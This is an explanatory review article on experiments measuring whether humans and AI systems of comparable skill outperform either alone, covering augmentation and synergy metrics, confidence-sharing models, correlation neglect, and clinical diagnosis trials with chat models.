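# Evaluating how well language models collaborate with human experts of comparable skill

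## What counts as working well with a partner of similar skill

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. For example, a doctor reads a scan with a program's diagnosis on the screen, or a translator corrects a machine's first draft. Increasingly, the AI system is a language model, a program trained on very large collections of text that can answer questions, write software or discuss a medical case in ordinary prose. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers run experiments on such pairs, mostly to find out whether the two together get better results than one of them alone.

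A human and a model have comparable skill when they score about the same on the same tasks done alone. A model that is far behind its human partner has little to offer, and a person who is far behind the model may do best to accept its answers. Partners of comparable skill could catch each other's mistakes, but the person could also drop a correct answer because the model gave a different one. Since neither has the better record, it is not obvious whose answer should stand when they disagree. Researchers examine this through joint-task studies, in which they have people do tasks with a model and compare the result with a baseline.

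### Establishing comparable skill

The direct method is to have the person and the model each do the same tasks alone. Their scores are the solo baselines, and every later claim about the pair depends on them.

Human baselines can vary widely with the test procedure. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures from ten benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) and ran 20 models on the same questions. The participants were English-speaking adults with no special expertise, most of them working online. They got 66.9% right after seeing the picture for 80 milliseconds, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the lower score and six beat the higher one, so for seven models the test procedure decided whether they counted as better than people. Published benchmarks rarely describe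 that procedure. Of the 101 benchmark reports Kang and colleagues reviewed, about half had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human testers.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting AI evaluations under which developers would state how many people were in a human baseline, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. In a joint-task study, the people who set the solo baseline should have the same time and tools as the people who later work with the model, because a specialist who ties with the model in ten minutes may be well ahead of it after an hour.

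Researchers can also place people and models on one scale, even when no two of them have answered all the same questions. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. Each test-taker gets a skill value *s*, each question gets a difficulty value *d*, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *s*)).

A test-taker whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when skill is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below. An algorithm looks for the values of skill (*s*) and difficulty (*d*) that best account for the record of right and wrong answers.

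In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) applied an extended version, which they called CAIMIRA, to quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question gives several clues, from hard to easy. They had over 300,000 responses from 155 experienced quiz players and about 70 AI systems, ranging from document-search programs to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading language models. Most players had tried only a few dozen questions, so the researchers grouped players of similar skill into composite test-takers of up to 15, who answered by majority vote.

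CAIMIRA gives each test-taker a skill value on each of several dimensions. Each question has a difficulty on every dimension and a set of weights, which add up to one, for how much each dimension matters to that question. The probability of a correct answer depends on the weighted sum of the gaps between skill and difficulty. The method estimates difficulties and weights from the wording of the question, so it can also handle questions that nobody has answered yet. Using more than five dimensions barely improved the predictions.

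People did best on questions that test what Gor and colleagues call abductive recall. These questions hint at a character or a plot without naming anything, so the player has to work out what the hints refer to before recalling the answer. The largest language models often did better than people on questions about historical events, where the clues point to particular people and places. Some models may have been trained on the quiz questions, which had been public since 2011. All the systems are from 2024 or earlier, so the study is out of date as a ranking of people against AI, but it is useful here because it separates how many questions a test-taker gets right from which ones.

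### Why equal averages can mislead

In an invented example using the formula above, a person has a skill of +1 at abductive recall and −1 at history, and a model has the reverse. A test draws half its questions from each subject, all with difficulty zero. The person and the model each get 73% of one half right and 27% of the other, so their overall scores are equal at 50%. If they always used the answer of whoever was stronger on that kind of question, they would score 73% together.

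Suppose a person and a model each get 70 of 100 questions right, and the pair can only choose between their two answers. If both are right on the same 70 questions, the pair can't score above 70. If they fail on entirely different questions, the pair could score as high as 100. The most the human can add is the share of tasks that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, called the complementarity region. In this example, it can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. How close the pair comes to that limit depends on how it settles disagreements.

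*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places people and models on the same scale. It adds human test-takers to the framework behind the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Average people score 0.55, skilled people from outside the field 1.54 and domain experts 2.54. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores 2.54, so it matches domain experts on this measure.

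That match holds only for technical and scientific tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had removed eight of 38 benchmarks because people find them easy and AI systems have found them hard. When those eight were included, the average person ranked above the domain expert, which is absurd. The human data are also thin, with two to four scores for most groups.

A follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single number with four. At the end of August 2026, it placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. The science tests reward breadth of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, the best model scored 95%, experts in the subject 81%, and highly educated people from other fields 22%, slightly worse than guessing. But only 6% of the possible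 combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently. Such scales are useful for a first guess at which model matches which expert, but they are too coarse to establish that a particular pair is equally skilled at a particular job. For that, an experimenter needs solo scores on the job itself.

### Augmentation and synergy

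A full joint-task study has three arms, or conditions: the human alone, the model alone, and both together. From these three scores Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two standards of success, which are easiest to read as differences:

augmentation = pair − human alone

synergy = pair − the better of human alone and model alone

Positive augmentation means that the person did better with the AI than without it. Positive synergy means that the pair did better than either partner would have alone, so the pair was worth forming, at least on the measure used.

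Augmentation can be positive while synergy is negative. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The workers were not experts, and the AI was not a language model. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance so that 22 of every 30 were right, but told the workers that it was 90% accurate. People alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Augmentation was therefore 69 − 55 = +14 points, and synergy was 69 − 73 = −4. The workers would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave, but without the AI-alone score, the experiment would have looked like a clear success.

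Cabrera and colleagues ran the same design with photographs of birds, again with crowdworkers and prepared answers. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 90%. Augmentation and synergy were both +9 points because people outscored the AI. The partners were also closer in skill than in the review task, with solo scores 8 points apart rather than 18.

The difference between the two tasks lies partly in what people could do about the AI's errors. The researchers concentrated those errors in two groups of items and showed some participants a note on each of these items that the AI did poorly on that type. In the bird task, one group consisted of two similar woodpeckers. People could tell them apart unaided, did worse when they saw only the AI's answer, and recovered when they also saw the note. In the review task, the notes were on very short texts and texts full of exclamation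 marks, but people who knew that the AI was probably wrong about these had no better answer of their own. They improved mostly by relying more on the AI for the other reviews.

Neither result is very precise. Each condition had about 25 people, and the overall gain over working alone was statistically significant only for those who saw the notes. The 95% interval ran from 6 to 22 points for the reviews and from 0 to 16 for the birds.

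Small studies of partners with comparable skill tend to underestimate synergy unless researchers correct for a statistical bias. Synergy compares the pair's score with the higher of the two partners' measured solo scores, and when the partners' true scores are equal, the higher measurement is usually an overestimate. For example, if a person and a model both truly score 75%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the higher measurement will be about 76.7% on average. A pair that also truly scores 75% would then appear to lose 1.7 points.

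### What happens on average

The best source for a base rate is the meta-analysis that the two definitions come from, which pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three arms, and found 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

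People did clearly better with AI than without it (augmentation, *g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but the pair did worse than its better member alone (negative synergy).

| Results included | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
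| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Results varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the effect sizes showed some synergy. The most important factor was which partner was better alone. Thomas Malone, one of the three authors, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits the bird and hotel review results, though the meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis. A third task by Cabrera and colleagues, on satellite images, is an exception. People scored about 90% alone against the AI's 73%, and working with the AI made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

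A simpler mechanism may partly explain the result. The human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. A stronger human can ignore the AI's bad advice and benefit from its good suggestions. When the AI is stronger, the pair does worse than the AI would have alone each time the human wrongly overrules it. If this explanation is right, the result reflects who made the final decision as much as who had the better judgement.

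The table does not separate out partners of comparable skill. It sorts results only by who was ahead, so a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of thirty. Near-equals fall close to the boundary between the +0.46 row and the −0.54 row, and a small improvement in the model could move a pair from one row to the other. This is one reason to doubt that findings from near-equals will carry over to stronger models.

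The type of task mattered too. There were losses on decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options or give a number. Results were significantly better on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, although the average gain on these tasks was not distinguishable from zero. Expertise made no visible difference, since the estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, with a wider interval for experts. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not help on average.

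Most of these systems predate current language models. The search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, and the typical AI partner was a classifier that proposed a label. Some, like the one in the bird experiment, were prepared answers presented as an AI's. Synergy seemed to improve over the period, from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the later studies show no overall effect in either direction.

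Newer evidence does not continue that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code and includes language models. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the authors made small checks. In October 2026 the collection contained 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them in the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and for those synergy was −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the outlying experiments, synergy was −0.20, still clearly below zero. The age of the systems in the first meta-analysis therefore does not account for its result. However, only a small minority of experiments measured all three arms, and they may differ from the rest.

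### The objection about learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments underrate human–AI pairs because they give people no chance to get good at the collaboration. They re-examined all 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no outcome feedback, so participants were not told the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants can hardly learn where the AI is reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave it in any condition.

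Berger and colleagues estimate synergy at −0.17 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.00) in studies without feedback and +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) in studies with it. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers: −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it. In their interpretation, explanations help only people who can check, over many cases, whether the AI's explanations go with correct answers. People who cannot check may just find the AI more convincing.

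The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, as the paper acknowledges. Both positive estimates are compatible with zero, and the more favourable one rests on 24 effect sizes. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In three studies with data on individual trials, participants moved over time towards the answers of the better-performing AI when they had informative signals to go by. Learning to follow a stronger partner can eliminate a loss, but to produce a gain people must also learn when their own answer is better, which is harder. The objection still has force for anyone interested in experts. A radiologist or programmer who has used the same tool for a year has seen far more than 30 cases and learned the outcomes of many of them, so we may learn little about that person from experiments with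 newcomers.

### Why the measurement matters

Comparing a human-model pair with the model alone matters for human oversight of AI, because many safety plans have a person review what a model proposes. If the pair is less accurate than the model alone, the review lowers average accuracy. The review may still be worth having if the reviewer catches rare and very serious errors, a benefit that a single accuracy score does not show.

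The other reason is to estimate how much AI speeds up expert work. This estimate measures augmentation as time saved, and it can be large even when the model would have finished sooner alone. An employer who wants to know whether the expert still adds something needs the synergy figure, which a study can provide only if it also runs the model alone.

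## Two near-equals judging the same evidence

Two near-equals gain from working together only if they can tell, case by case, whose answer is more reliable. The most precise evidence on how they do this comes from pairs of people looking at the same images, with no AI involved.

### Two people and a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to spot a faint target. Each trial showed them two displays in succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Both displays had six striped patches in a circle, and in one display a single patch, the target, had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the target. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. In most of the experiments, they then learned which display was correct.

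The researchers varied how much the odd patch stood out. They plotted how often each person chose the second display against the contrast difference between the two displays. Each person's results form an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for people who can detect smaller differences. The slope of the curve is the person's sensitivity, *s*. A curve fitted to the joint answers gives the pair's sensitivity on the same scale.

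Bahrami and colleagues predicted the pair's sensitivity by assuming that people can tell each other how confident they are, but nothing more detailed about what they saw. In their model, each person perceives the true contrast difference, *c*, with a random error of standard deviation σ, and sensitivity is inversely proportional to σ. A person's confidence is the perceived difference divided by σ, positive for the second display and negative for the first. The pair adds the two values and chooses the display that matches the sign of the total. When the two people disagree, they therefore follow the more confident one.

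Each confidence value has an average of *c*/σ and a standard deviation of 1. If the two people's errors are independent, the sum has an average of *c*/σ₁ + *c*/σ₂ and a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the average by the standard deviation shows how well the pair can detect the difference, and therefore

pair sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

If *s*₁ is the stronger member's sensitivity and *s*₂ the weaker member's, the pair beats the stronger member only when (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2 is greater than *s*₁. This requires *s*₂ to be more than √2 − 1 times *s*₁, or about 41% of it.

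The table compares this rule with the three alternatives that Bahrami and colleagues considered, for one matched pair and one badly mismatched pair.

| What the two people share | Pair sensitivity | Members at 1 and 1 | Members at 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Choices only, following whoever has the better record | the higher of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
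| Choices and confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| What each saw and, separately, how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.41 | 1.02 |

If a person with a sensitivity of 1 detects a given contrast difference correctly 84% of the time, two such people sharing confidence would be right 92% of the time. If the second person's sensitivity is only 0.2, that person alone is right 58% of the time and the pair is right 80% of the time, less often than the stronger person alone. This happens because the confidence-sharing rule gives both people's confidence the same weight, even though the weaker person's confidence fluctuates just as much and contains less information.

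The experiments supported the confidence rule. In 15 pairs whose weaker member had more than half the stronger member's sensitivity, the joint answers were significantly better than the stronger member's own. With 11 other pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, choosing at random on each trial. Pairs gained when the noise was equal or absent. They showed no reliable gain when it was unequal, and usually did worse than their stronger member when the weaker one had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity. The unequal pairs also fell well short of the last row of the table. This suggests that people could not communicate what they saw separately from how reliable it was, although they may have done so and then used the information badly.

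Two further experiments tested talking and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and learned the correct answers but could not talk, and they did no better than their more accurate member. Eleven pairs talked but never learned the correct answers, and they still outperformed their more accurate member. Feedback may therefore matter less when partners can communicate their confidence accurately, which qualifies the objection that human–AI experiments give people too little feedback. People apparently could do this with each other, but that does not show that they can do it with a model.

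Feedback also failed to protect badly matched pairs. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), the less sensitive member of each pair received extra noise throughout the session, and both members saw after every trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs, who could not talk and instead marked their confidence on a five-step scale, did about as well as their better member. Perhaps people who talk treat each other as equals even when the results show that they are not. All the participants were men from one Danish university, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere.

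Similar skill also matters when the judges do not talk to each other. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* pooled separate ratings of spine images. The pooled ratings beat the best rater when the raters performed similarly, but did worse than that rater when their performance differed too much.

### When the partners make the same mistakes

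The confidence formula assumes that the partners' errors are independent. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, which studied people paired with image classifiers, not language models. In their model, each partner produces a noisy score for every possible answer, and the correlation ρ measures how much their scores err in the same direction. A statistical program combines the scores optimally.

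If *h* and *m* are the strengths of the human's and the machine's evidence (the size of the signal relative to the noise), the strength of the best combination is given by

combined strength² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)

For equal partners, this simplifies to *h* × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). The gain is largest when their errors are independent and disappears when their errors are identical.

For example, suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a person and a machine each get 75% right.

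- **Independent errors (ρ = 0).** Both are right on 56% of questions, exactly one is right on 38%, and both are wrong on 6%. The best combination gets 83%, because confidence identifies the right partner in about seven of ten disagreements.
- **Shared errors (ρ = 0.7).** Both are right on 65%, exactly one is right on 20%, and both are wrong on 15%. The best combination gets 77%.

The complementarity region, where only the human is right, shrinks from 19% to 10%. The remaining disagreements are also harder to settle.

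An accuracy gap reduces the gain further. When *h* equals ρ*m*, the formula gives a combined strength of *m*, so the person adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.4 and two possible answers, that happens when the machine gets 75% right and the person 61%. The ratio of *h* to *m* is then 0.4, which is close to the 41% threshold for human pairs only by coincidence, because this threshold changes with the correlation.

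To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people identify objects such as bears and ovens in distorted photographs, a task that needs no expertise. Each person labelled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers, each trained to four different levels on the distorted images, labelled the same photographs. On the least distorted images, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers. Pairing a person with a classifier could therefore improve accuracy more than pairing two people or two classifiers of the same accuracy.

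Steyvers and colleagues asked whether a human–machine pair beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, which is a different standard from synergy. Both the theory and the data from 320 comparisons showed that this happens only in a fairly narrow band where the human and the machine have similar accuracy. The band would be wider, though still limited, if their errors were uncorrelated. Within the band, adding a person to a classifier could help more than adding a second classifier, even when the second classifier was more accurate than the person.

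Confidence helped here too. On the most distorted images, the combination got 74.8% right when the program used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it had only their chosen labels.

These scores show what a well-informed program can extract from two sets of answers. The participants never saw the classifiers' answers, so the study does not show how well a person would use them. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) also object that models of this kind rest on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed scores. They instead sort decisions by reliance pattern, which records whether the human, the AI and the final answer were each right.

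### When the model repeats what the person knows

In practice the person usually has to combine the two judgments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who does not realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of a key test result, and so counts the result twice. This is an example of correlation neglect, the economists' term for treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

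The same six researchers, five of them at MIT, developed the idea in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a question has two possible answers, and each partner has a number of cues, or pieces of evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds up the evidence as

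total = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

where β is trust. It is 1 if the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, and lower if the person discounts it. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's evidence than without it.

Under the model, when partners are equally skilled and both answers are equally likely in advance, the pair beats either partner alone at any level of trust, unless the overlap is total. At full trust, neglecting the overlap makes the person too confident but doesn't change the decision. The correct allowance would shrink both partners' evidence by the same factor, so the total would keep the same sign.

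The result changes when one answer is much more common than the other, as with a rare disease, because the double-counted evidence then outweighs the base rate. Suppose the answer is "yes" in one case in five, the overlap is 90%, and each partner would get 84% right alone. By the model's formulas, a trusting person who ignores the overlap gets 83% right, worse than either partner alone.

When partners differ in skill, the pair can be less accurate than its better member, even if both answers are equally likely. For a person who gets 76% right alone, with full trust and a 90% overlap, the pair's accuracy falls from 76% to 75% as the assistant's own accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. The pair gets back to 76% once the assistant reaches 74%, and the assistant alone overtakes the pair at 77%. The pair therefore outperforms both partners working alone only within that range of about three points.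 With a 50% overlap, the upper end of the range rises to 82%.

In this example the harm is small and comes from an assistant much weaker than the person. WebWire's press release of 30 November 2026, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, leaves out that restriction and says performance suffers more when the AI is more capable.

Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, a dataset in which online crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers, each assigned at random to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The workers were not experts, and both models were much more accurate than they were. Overall, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with a model, and Kong and colleagues did not observe a better assistant making decisions worse.

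| Model | Model alone | Worker with model | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | +0.8 |

Workers did better with the more accurate model, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers. This is consistent with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found an average loss when the AI was the stronger partner. The small gain with Llama was not statistically significant.

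The main problem in these data was that workers trusted the language models too little. Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285 (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the models' evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, their model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%. The preferred estimates of overlap are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Another method gives 48% and 37%, which reverses the order of the two language models but is still well below 86%. The data rule out workers who ignored the overlap completely, but they do not show how well workers allowed for it. ChatBench is therefore weak evidence about correlation neglect, and collaboration with an expert who knows largely the same things as the language model remains untested.

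The researchers also simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the worker's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the model in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers had an advantage because they could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

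That advantage is probably larger in expert work, which is very different from the tasks in these studies. Each study involves single judgements with a fixed set of possible answers, and none has a person and a model divide up a longer task. An expert working with a language model can question its reasoning, look for new evidence or hand over part of the job. These actions can change how much the partners' knowledge overlaps and which mistakes they share, but the formulas treat both as fixed.

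## Clinicians with diagnostic software and chat models

Medical studies can show how experts use AI advice on the kinds of cases they see at work. Some record the clinician's answer before and after the advice, so researchers can count how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. Campagner and colleagues made this count for seven studies in which clinicians and an AI system had fairly similar accuracy when working alone, with gaps of 1 to 11 points.

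None of the seven systems was a language model. Five were simulated, so no working diagnostic program produced the advice. These studies covered knee MRI scans, heart tracings (ECGs) and three kinds of endoscopy. The other two studies, on spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy, used real AI tools.

### The eight reliance patterns

In all seven studies, clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight reliance patterns. Campagner and colleagues write each pattern as three digits, for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table gives their counts for two of the studies.

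| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, and the final answer is wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, but the clinician finds the right answer | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Clinician wrong, and rejects the AI's right answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Clinician wrong, and adopts the AI's right answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Clinician right, but adopts the AI's wrong answer | 21 | 540 |
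| 101 | Clinician right, and rejects the AI's wrong answer | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, but the clinician abandons the right answer | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, and the final answer is right | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Human correction means that when the final answer follows the clinician rather than the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right, so 101 must be more common than 010 in the table. Algorithmic correction means that when the final answer follows the AI rather than the clinician, the clinician's first answer is wrong more often than right, so 011 must be more common than 100.

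Suppose clinicians never depart from an answer they share with the AI, so 001 and 110 never occur. The final answers then differ from the AI's only where the clinician overruled it. Each justified overruling adds a right answer to the AI's score and each unjustified one subtracts a right answer, so the pair beats the AI only if justified overrulings outnumber unjustified ones, which is human correction. Similarly, the final answers differ from the clinician's first answers only where the clinician switched to the AI's answer. The pair beats the clinician only if those switches correct more answers than they make wrong, which is algorithmic correction. Synergy means beating both the AI and the clinician alone, so it requires both corrections.

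Real clinicians do sometimes abandon a shared answer. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a general condition, in which *P* is the share of all decisions that follow a pattern. The pair achieves synergy exactly when

*P*(101) − *P*(010) > *P*(110) − *P*(001), and

*P*(011) − *P*(100) > *P*(110) − *P*(001)

The left-hand sides measure the strength of human correction and of algorithmic correction. The right-hand side is the net loss from abandoning shared answers, which is negative if clinicians fix more shared errors than the number of shared correct answers they replace with wrong ones. These conditions follow from counting alone, so they hold in any dataset. They can be used to locate a gain or a loss, but not to explain why clinicians overruled the AI well or badly.

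In the knee MRI study, 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI. The radiologists were initially right in 1,181 of 1,548 decisions (76%), and the AI was right in 1,242 (80%). When the two disagreed, the radiologists overruled the AI's right answer 238 times and its wrong answer 202 times, which left them with 36 fewer right answers than if they had always accepted the AI's. When the two agreed, the radiologists changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and only one wrong answer to a right one, a net loss of another 10. They finished with 1,196 right answers (77%), 46 fewer than the AI.

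Algorithmic correction did hold, with 46 good switches and 21 bad ones, a net gain of 25. After the loss of 10, the radiologists finished 15 decisions ahead of their own first answers. Augmentation was +1 point and synergy was −3 points. At least one partner was right in 95% of the decisions, so the radiologists could have gained a lot by settling disagreements better.

The colorectal study had 21 endoscopists classify lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. Alone, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the AI 73%. Human correction produced 954 gains and 251 losses relative to the AI's answers, and algorithmic correction produced 827 gains and 540 losses relative to the endoscopists' first answers. The endoscopists also corrected 245 errors that they and the AI had both made, but switched to a wrong answer in 173 cases where both had been right, a net gain of 72. In total,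 they made 775 more correct decisions than the AI and 359 more than in their own first answers. Their final accuracy was 80%, a synergy of about +3 points. A second look at the video could account for some of this improvement without the AI, especially the 245 corrected errors, where the AI's answer was also wrong.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. The other two used spinal X-rays, where the pair scored 88% against 79% for orthopaedists alone and 78% for the AI, and videos of ulcerative colitis, where the pair scored 84% against 83% for clinicians alone and 80% for the AI. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction failed in the four without synergy.

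Campagner and colleagues conclude that synergy depends mainly on how the partners settle disagreements, and less on how accurate each is alone. Their data cannot separate the two factors, because the clinicians were more accurate than the AI in all three studies with synergy and less accurate in all four without. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across a much larger set of experiments. It is also harder for people to correct the AI when it is more accurate than they are, because the AI is then right in most of the disagreements.

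The individual results warrant some caution. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is based on seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Some published counts also do not match the stated numbers of clinicians and cases. For example, 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the published count is 1,548. One of the four failures was nearly a tie, with 336 justified overrulings and 350 unjustified ones.

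### Randomised trials of chat models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early trial of a chat model, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Blinded graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

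Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. This comparison was slightly unfair to the physicians, who wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-only condition over several rounds. The trial took place in late 2023, when many doctors had hardly used a chat model, and its results are weak evidence about today's models.

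Some of the same researchers then tried to improve the collaboration with the same type of model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's opinion first and 43 gave their own first. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial.

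*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants were mostly French, and three quarters were kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group listed up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their list. The control group had neither GPT-5 nor other reference sources.

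In September 2026, news reports described a trial in which certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but no more accurate. One report, Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), cites a medRxiv preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. Their trial, ALLIANCE, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified in Europe for medical use since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three patients from published case reports. Only about a quarter of them were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah.

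These four trials all tested the AI on its own, so they allow an estimate of synergy. The scores are medians for the 2024 trial and averages or percentages for the others.

| AI system and trial | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | AI alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
| GPT-4 as partner, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | +10 | −2 |
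| GPT-4 as partner, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | +7 | −5 |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | +20.3 | −19.6 |
| Prof. Valmed, rheumatology | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −1.7 | −1.7 |

None of the trials found synergy. The shortfalls were smallest in ALLIANCE and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, whose doctors did not score significantly below the AI alone. In most rows, the AI scored far higher than the doctors. Only ALLIANCE tested partners of comparable skill, and both were wrong about two thirds of the time. On a more lenient measure, which counted a case as solved if any of three diagnoses was right, the doctors scored 49.2% with the software and 39.2% without it, and the software alone scored 47.6%. The difference between the two groups of doctors was not statistically significant, and three cases are too few to say much about either partner.

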